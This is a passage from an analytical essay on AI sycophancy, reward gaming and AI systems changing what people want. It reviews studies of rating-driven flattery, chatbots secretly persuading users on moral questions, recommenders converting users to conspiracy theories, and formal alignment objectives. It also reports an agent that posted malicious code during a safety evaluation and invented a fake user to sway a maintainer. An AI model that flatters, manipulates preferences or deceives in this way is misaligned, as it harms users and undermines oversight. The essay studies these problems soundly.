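Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation because they are trying to get something done, and that each exploit amounts to a bug report. The argument is persuasive for code, because people run it and see whether it works, but less so for the gambling pharmacist, who would have been pleased with the reply.

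### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that chatbots flatter only partly because raters reward flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that Williams and colleagues had used as safety data, 8.6 points in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the reply was right to agree because the user had said something true.

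When the user had made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open website may choose whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment encouraged its raters to weigh values. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes would therefore score flattery in such cases higher than one trained on Community Alignment's ratings.

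They also gave 14 language models a profile of the user just before the question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. It matters that current models already respond to profiles, because profiles let the trained model in therapy talk pick out vulnerable users. This test doesn't show which part of the current models' training is responsible.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. After the models had been trained to imitate good responses, but before they were trained on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of texts to imitate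 probably matters more than users' tastes.

These results count against treating every flattering chatbot as an agent that has learned to exploit its raters. They also show that ordinary preference training doesn't usually produce the amplification in the earlier calculation, where a 70% preference became near-constant flattery. But the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used published datasets. None learned from its own users' live reactions, as the updated GPT-4o did, so the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's account.

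### What this means for the Bayesian argument

None of these systems is a CIRL agent. They have no explicit prior over θ, and their training doesn't involve inferring what a rating reveals about the person who gave it. Their behavior is therefore not evidence against the argument that a single Bayesian agent would discount approval it had produced itself.

Defenders of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can explain what went wrong. In therapy talk, the policy distinguished vulnerable users from the rest, but the scoring counted everyone's approval equally. If the agent had modeled vulnerable users as approving of encouragement whether or not it was good for them, it would not have treated their approval as evidence of benefit and would have had no reason to seek it.

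The defenders were less right about designers. Developers now build, on a large scale, systems very like Taylor's two-model agent, because approval is easy to collect and training on it doesn't require a theory of how approval relates to what people want.

Even such a theory would not always be enough. Lang and colleagues tested a learning algorithm that knew exactly what the rater could see and what the rater would believe. In three of four small tests it found the best policy where standard RLHF had not, though one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the policy it learned still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the rater's choices how much to value success with suppression and success without it. A reward function can place an enormous value on succeeding with errors suppressed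 and still fit every choice the rater could make. The outcome then depends on the agent's prior, as it did with heroin, so the critics' point also applies to a routine software task.

In 2016, Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulates its informant. In November 2026, he warned publicly about trained systems, saying in a Toronto talk that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Field also writes, without quoting anyone, that AI systems are learning to game the grading process. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then invented a second user to persuade the code's maintainer to accept it. This was deception but not feedback tampering, because the maintainer was an obstacle to the task and not the source of the agent's reward.

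The warning is consistent with the earlier claim, which was about Bayesian agents, not systems that learn by trial and error to score well. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same week, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

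## When the agent changes what the person wants

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong describes a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and truthfully says they wouldn't enjoy them. Their AI system knows they would come to love strawberries after a few tries, so it talks them into trying some, and strawberries become their favourite food. Armstrong thinks this seems fine. Forcing heroin on the person clearly isn't fine, even though in both cases the person would afterwards sincerely say they want what the agent gave them.

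In most of the earlier cases, the person had a fixed preference and only their answers changed. Here the preference itself changes, so conservation of expected evidence, which concerns fixed facts, gives no protection. The agent can make "This person will want strawberries next month" true, just as it can make "The kitchen is clean" true.

An agent that prevented all such changes would be no better, since it would have to keep people from learning how their own tastes develop. Armstrong would like the agent to argue with people but not force them. But for a very capable agent the two might be almost the same, because if it can predict which sentence will persuade someone, arguing works as reliably as force. Armstrong concludes that designers have to build in human judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Shah, who had defended assistance games against the charge of rigging,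 agreed that they "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge.

If the taste for strawberries can be described as fixed, so can the taste for heroin. The person may always have had a preference for strawberries once they were used to them, just as people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, without their values changing. Applied to heroin, this description leads back to the compound reward function that Armstrong's agent used to justify giving the drug.

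### How easily people change

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and those that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

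The chatbot always pushed people's ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. People found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this alone that people didn't notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect.

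People also change their answers without anyone persuading them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When shown the same pair again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their decision rule over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't show what caused a change.

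*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, includes instructions for classifying transcripts. They count a change in someone's values as a distortion if the person doesn't endorse it or if it conflicts with their "authentic values", and add that some changes are appropriate. The new lover of strawberries and the new heroin user both endorse the change, so whether either change is a distortion depends entirely on which values count as authentic.

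### A decision problem in which the reward function moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal shape, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the states of the world.
- Θ, the reward parameters the person might have. Each θ stands for a whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
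- A, the agent's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the agent takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person with parameter θ gives to that step.

In CIRL, θ is hidden but fixed. Here it can change, partly because of the agent's action. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every θ and how each arises, so none of the failures in their examples are due to ignorance about the person. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

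Suppose an agent can deliver A, B or nothing. The person values A at 5, B at −5 and getting nothing at 0. The agent can first influence the person, who then values B at 10 and still values A at 5.

| Plan | Value to the initial self | Value to the influenced self |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver A | 5 | 5 |
| Influence, then deliver B | −5 | 10 |

If the person's initial self is the judge, the agent should deliver A. If their final self is the judge, the agent should influence them and deliver B, for a reward of 10 instead of 5. Both answers are calculated correctly, so the agent needs a rule about whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The last column assumes that the agent influences the person only if it gains by doing so.

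| Notion of alignment | What the agent aims for | Plan in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person judges each step as they are at that step. | influence, B |
| Final reward | The person judges every step as they are at the end. | influence, B |
| Initial reward | The person judges every step as they were at the start. | A |
| Natural shifts reward | The judge of each step is the person as they would have been by then had the agent done nothing. | A |
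| Constrained real-time reward | The person judges each step as they are, but the agent may only use plans under which their preferences develop as they would have without it. | A |
| Myopic reward | The person judges the present step, and the agent ignores all later ones. | A |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct judges everything. | depends on the choice |
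| ParetoUD | Every possible self must rate the plan at least as high as inaction, and no other such plan may be better for one self without being worse for another. | A |

Delivering A looks right if B is heroin. If B is strawberries, the person misses out on what would have been their favourite food.

### Does every notion fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude from small examples that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who initially values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, those values change to 100 and −100. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so the agent converts him. Under final reward, it would do so even with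 only one step.

Relying on Bob's initial self protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his reward function, the agent keeps him that way. If he later changed his mind by himself, the agent would change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

A person's initial self can also want something that will change them for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he achieved it. An agent that serves his initial self motivates him to write and then keeps him writing, even though his later self rates each step at −10. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because he would have stayed ambitious without the agent, and so does myopic reward. A myopic recommender also picks clickbait every time, because the loss of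 trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues fault the remaining two rules, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, for being too cautious. Under both, the agent leaves Bob alone. But their verdicts on the five examples they work through in full don't show much harm from this caution. Constrained real-time reward leads to the default action in all five, and they mark that as acceptable or roughly acceptable every time. ParetoUD leads to it in four, with the same marks, and they find the fifth hard to assess. Their case against caution relies instead on tutoring and therapy, where changing people is much of the purpose. That case is reasonable, but it shows only that the two rules suit some products badly.

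ParetoUD is also less cautious than it looks, because it protects each self only against ending up worse off than without the agent. In the example with A and B, it rules out inaction because both selves prefer A to getting nothing. If the agent makes ten deliveries, delivering A every time is worth 50 to each self. Influencing the person and then delivering A five times and B five times is worth 0 to the initial self and 75 to the influenced one. ParetoUD allows this plan because the initial self rates it no lower than getting nothing, and no other permitted plan is better for one self without being worse for the other. If B is heroin, the agent may create an addict as long as it delivers enough A to compensate the initial self.

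Examples like these show that a rule can fail, but not how often. They also depend on numbers the researchers chose, and on adding and comparing different selves' values, which philosophers dispute. But Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument. They describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. Tired Diana values the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same. Anyone who would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone is relying on something besides the numbers, so no rule based only on the numbers, including any new one, can get both cases right.

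The argument holds as long as the numbers omit whatever distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it relies partly on an incomplete description. Perhaps Diana, even when tired, is glad to have a trainer who ignores her complaints, while Bob would be appalled to learn what the recommender was doing. A fuller description would include these attitudes, and the two cases would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice. For a single product they might not have to, since the makers of a fitness app can decide in advance to go by what users want when they feel energised. A general assistant has to handle both kinds of case, so its makers can't settle the question this way.

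Developers already choose among these rules, usually without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues compare training recommender systems on engagement to optimizing real-time reward. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to optimizing final reward, because the rater judges a reply after it has affected them.

### Holding the standard to an uninfluenced self

Counterfactual reward modelling, which judges the agent by the answers people would have given under a default policy, is closest to natural shifts reward. If the default is to do nothing, the person in the example would have kept valuing B at −5, so the agent delivers A. It has no reason to create a taste for either heroin or strawberries.

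If the person's tastes change anyway, the agent oddly respects or ignores the new taste depending on who caused it. Suppose the agent serves a fruit salad with strawberries in it, without planning to influence anyone, and the person discovers that they love them. They now ask for strawberries every day. Under the default policy there would have been no fruit salad, so the standard still puts strawberries at −5, and the agent brings A to someone who sincerely wants B. If a friend had served the salad, the same change would have happened under the default policy, and the agent would bring strawberries.

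Designers could pick a more generous default, such as offering strawberries once and saying truthfully that many people learn to like them. The standard would then be what the person would want after hearing this offer. This seems the best way to allow welcome changes in what the person wants without giving the agent control over its goal, but designers must first decide that the offer is a fair way to change someone's mind.

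### Letting people say how they may change

Perhaps people can make that decision themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference that ordinary reward learning leaves out. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes they had no racist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how one acquires preferences. A person might be happy to learn to like opera but object to acquiring the taste through subliminal messages. On one account the paper cites, such methods are wrong because people who don't know what changed them can't understand why they want what they want. That account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning.

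Suppose the initial self in the example places a value m on acquiring the new taste. Influence followed by B is then worth m − 5 to them, which beats A when m is above 10. Someone who wants to be less fussy about food might well have an m above 10 for strawberries, and almost everyone's m for heroin would be far below 10. In both cases, the agent can do the right thing by serving the initial self. Carroll and colleagues suggest an extension of this kind because their reward functions express views about influence only indirectly.

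But m can change too. If the designers let the agent use the latest m, it can influence people's views about changing, just as it influenced their tastes. If they freeze m at the start, they lock in those views, and Bob the conspiracy theorist can veto ever being talked out of his theory. Franklin and colleagues point to a related difficulty with asking what people would want after calm, informed reflection. That standard is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their more emotional moments reveal their true preferences.

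Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into limits on the agent. It pursues its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

- Inner coherence: the person's urges, goals, identity and values don't end up in lasting conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: the person, as they are at the end, doesn't regret what happened.
- Bounded influence: their preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
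- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind their preferences don't become less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less sure the agent is of what they want, the more it keeps their options open.

Several of these conditions don't separate strawberries from heroin. A heroin user may endorse the outcome as sincerely as a strawberry lover, and the belief "you will want more once you have tried it" is true of both. A limit on the size of the change doesn't distinguish them either, because in the example the value of B changes by 15 whatever B is. Coherence and empowerment do better, because an addiction conflicts with the rest of a person's life and narrows their future, while a taste for strawberries does neither. An agent that met all five conditions would therefore probably distinguish Armstrong's two cases correctly.

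The formula for bounded influence needs repair, however. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

They limit both the sum of Δ(t) over time and its value at each step. They intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person can ever be from the baseline, however slowly the change happens. The sum counts a lasting change at every step. Someone who learns to love strawberries and stays at a distance of 15 adds 150 to the sum in ten steps and 1,500 in a hundred, so over a long enough period the limit on the sum forbids any permanent change, welcome or not.

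Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the distance measure, the size of each allowance and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also concede that how a person would have developed alone is a poor standard when the person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because respecting the person may require changing those preferences. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its first test, but their own framework likewise needs someone to say which changes are improvements.

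### People who are still finding out

Some apparent changes of preference are discoveries. A person who tries several film genres and settles on thrillers may have preferred thrillers all along. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that watches such a person choose and tries to infer the reward function the person is discovering. The person observes how much they enjoyed each film, but the predictor observes only which films they picked.

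What the agent can learn depends on what it may assume about the person. Suppose it assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. It can then predict their favourite well by guessing whatever they chose last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this predictor's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no predictor can be sure of learning more than the favourite. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally, and their choices would be the same in either case.

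The predictor can learn the whole reward function if the person chooses by the Boltzmann model, using estimates of their own enjoyment that approach the truth quickly enough. It counts how often they pick each option and works backwards. With two genres, the estimated difference in value is

(1/β) × log(share of thrillers / share of comedies)

Suppose β = 1 and a person ends up choosing thrillers 80% of the time, which implies a true difference of log 4 = 1.39. If they chose evenly for their first 100 films, their overall share of thrillers after 1,000 films is 77%, and the predictor estimates 1.21. After 10,000 films the share is 79.7% and the estimate is 1.37, because the early experiments make up a smaller part of the record. A similar guarantee holds in general. If the person's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the predictor's total error grows only slightly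 faster, so its average error shrinks. This requires that the predictor know β and that the person keep choosing every option now and then. That a predictor can also match the person's choice probabilities this well is still a conjecture.

These results help when the person doesn't yet know what they like, a case the original CIRL game leaves out. But they assume that the person has a fixed reward function to discover, and that the predictor only watches. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the second assumption. In its model, a robot intercepts the person's choice and may substitute another, so the robot decides what the person gets to learn about. For example, it might choose a desk arrangement that is better for the person's posture and that they would never have tried.

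When the agent chooses what a person experiences, it becomes hard to tell whether the person has discovered what they like or the agent has changed what they like. If an agent gives one person strawberries ten times and another person heroin ten times, and each then starts asking for more, the two leave the same record of choices. A predictor that assumes both are learning what they want will conclude that each chose badly at first and then discovered what they had wanted all along.
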